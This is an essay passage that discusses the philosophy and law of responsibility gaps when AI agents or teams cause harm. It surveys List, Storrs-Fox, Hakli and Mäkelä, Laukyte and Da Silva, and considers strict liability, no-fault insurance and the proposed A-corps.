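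Storrs-Fox argues that a company's human employees don't form a group agent of their own that could be blamed. A company's left-handed employees don't form one, because they have no goals and take no actions as a group apart from the rest of the company. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents wouldn't change this. Similarly, the AI agents don't form a group agent merely because they are all programs. A managed team is a stronger candidate, because it has its own task and its own way of dividing the work.

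The argument's weakest assumption is that only people can supply the moral understanding. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that firms can be moral agents without being conscious, so an AI agent's lack of consciousness may not disqualify it. List adds that what matters is whether an organisation as a whole responds to moral reasons, whatever the mechanism. If AI agents in a compliance department could reliably recognise a wrongful order and stop it, Storrs-Fox would need to explain what a human compliance officer adds.

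### When nobody is fully responsible

The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left what philosophers call a responsibility gap. List adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a gap arises when an agent that we don't regard as capable of bearing responsibility does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and an ordinary person would have been responsible for doing the same thing. The ferry company's case fits this definition because the law held neither the company nor any individual fully responsible.

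A panel of AI reviewers could leave a similar gap. Suppose it approves a faulty patch that shuts down a hospital's booking system. List thinks that people can share responsibility for what an AI system does only if they had one of three roles:

- **Enacting:** they knowingly and willingly operated the system, like an engineer who sends it patches to review.
- **Authorising:** they owned, provided or regulated it, like the director who approved its use.
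- **Designing:** they created it or set its rules, like the developer who chose how to combine the votes.

All three might have taken reasonable care. List compares them to parents, who help make their children who they are but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

List's solution for companies is to hold the company itself responsible, for example by fining it or restricting its permission to operate. He thinks AI systems could also bear responsibility in principle, but not merely because holding them responsible would be convenient. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does just because nobody else is to blame. A responsible agent must be able to make moral judgments and respond to them, have the information needed for those judgments, and control what it does.

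List therefore proposes that regulators permit powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to bear responsibility. Autonomous AI systems in such settings would have to meet the same standard or have legal representatives who take full responsibility for them. Where neither the system nor anyone else would otherwise be responsible, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they did nothing wrong. He also mentions a proposal to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct the systems' decisions. For a managed team, that record would need to include the messages between agents.

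If the panel's act counts as the company's act, there may be no gap to fill, because the company can already answer for it. The law generally takes this approach. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system has legal personhood, and courts trace what AI systems do to legal persons, including companies. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as separate from the airline. But a company can be liable without being morally to blame, as employers often are for their employees' negligence. So the ruling doesn't settle whether a chatbot, or a more capable team, can be an agent.

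### Whether companies or robots can be morally responsible

List's proposals assume that companies, at least, can be morally responsible. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) think that neither companies nor robots can be. People create a collective to serve their purposes, design the procedure by which it forms its views, and carry out all its actions. Even when the collective reaches a conclusion that none of them holds, it does so because they built it that way. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the members are ultimately responsible.

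Robots can act without continuous human control, so the case against them is different. It relies on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann loves philosophy and works on it twelve hours a day. Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, prefers a more varied life. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed into holding Ann's values, which she now endorses whenever she reflects on them. The two women are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, but only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä argue similarly that a robot with every capacity morality requires would still not be responsible, because engineers gave it values it can't get rid of.

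Genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a mercenary, raised by a tyrannical father, who comes to reject his values and becomes a peace activist. A robot that learns from rewards can't reject the reward function that drives its learning. However, they say that the influence needn't come from another agent. Evolution has given people some desires that are very hard to shed, such as the desire to avoid pain, and it isn't clear why these don't undermine human responsibility.

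On this account, a team's responsibility passes to its members, but if they are all AI agents, they can't bear it because engineers made them. It would then have to fall on the people behind the team, who may have been careful. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that groups of people and robots can't be responsible either, so they would reject Storrs-Fox's mixed Boeing. Their arguments may be right, but they still leave cases where no one is responsible for what the team does.

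Laukyte (2017), by contrast, argues in *Artificial agents among us* that we already give rights and duties to companies, which are no more human than programs are. It would therefore be inconsistent to refuse similar recognition to an artificial agent that meets the conditions that justify this treatment. The agent must act rationally and interact with other agents, and we must be able to ascribe responsibility and personhood to it. Its rights would depend on its abilities and bring duties with them, so an agent with the right to make a contract would also have to carry it out.

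Laukyte is right that the objection can't just be that AI systems aren't human. But as List acknowledges, people make up group agents such as companies, while they typically only design AI systems and set them running. A managed team of AI agents inside a company falls in between, because people make up the company but not the team. Critics also fear that AI personhood would help people avoid responsibility, and Undark (2026) reports that some American states are writing laws to prohibit such personhood.

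### Whether someone must always be liable

Da Silva's reply to List, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, accepts that gaps can arise but rejects List's conditions for permitting AI. Building AI that is a moral agent may prove impossible, and waiting for it could deprive patients of tools that diagnose diseases more accurately than doctors do. Regulators can test such tools and withdraw bad ones without treating them as moral agents.

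Da Silva thinks strict liability creates too much responsibility, the opposite problem to a responsibility gap. If no person was fully responsible for a harm, it seems unfair to make someone bear its full cost. Some members of a company have at least agreed to take on legal responsibility for what it does, but nobody has yet done so for autonomous AI. The makers of a system that keeps learning may also lose contact with it once it is on the market. Da Silva suggests that no-fault insurance could compensate people harmed by medical AI without pretending that anyone was to blame.

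These objections are weaker when a company runs the AI system. The company chose to use the panel of reviewers, profits from it and can switch it off. Da Silva grants that the most plausible form of strict liability applies the existing rules for companies, which fits the view that the panel's acts are the company's. Insurance would pay the hospital, but it would give the company a reason to improve the panel only if careless companies paid higher premiums.

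### When there is no company behind the system

In an open network, a harm may not be the act of any company. Suppose a repair firm's agent misreads a manual and tells another agent that a certain boiler valve doesn't need checking. Agents belonging to a dozen firms and households pass the advice on, each shortening it a little. Eventually a household's agent cancels an inspection, and the boiler leaks carbon monoxide. No owner knew of the advice or approved it, and each agent contributed only a small part of the error.

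Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed responsibility gaps created by AI are cases of either collective agency or the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. The boiler network belongs with the second problem because it has no shared goal or decision procedure. Investigators would have to trace what each owner, developer and platform operator did. That may be difficult because, as AIhub points out, the usual way of establishing fault assumes that the agents are human, that they made decisions one after another, and that investigators can follow the causes.

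One response is to make an organisation responsible for every agent. Storrs-Fox would require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that would continue to exist as its AI agents came and went, and would connect their actions to identifiable people. Courts could still hold its owners personally liable if they had given it too little money or used it to hide fraud.

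An A-corp would help most when a single agent caused the harm. If twelve A-corps had each passed on the bad advice, the injured household would know whom to sue but not how to divide the blame. A no-fault fund could pay the household without settling that question. The platform could collect contributions from everyone who used it, and it might also owe something for having designed the network's rules. But if the agents communicated only through a shared technical standard, there might be no platform to collect the money. A government would then have to make the agents' owners insure them.
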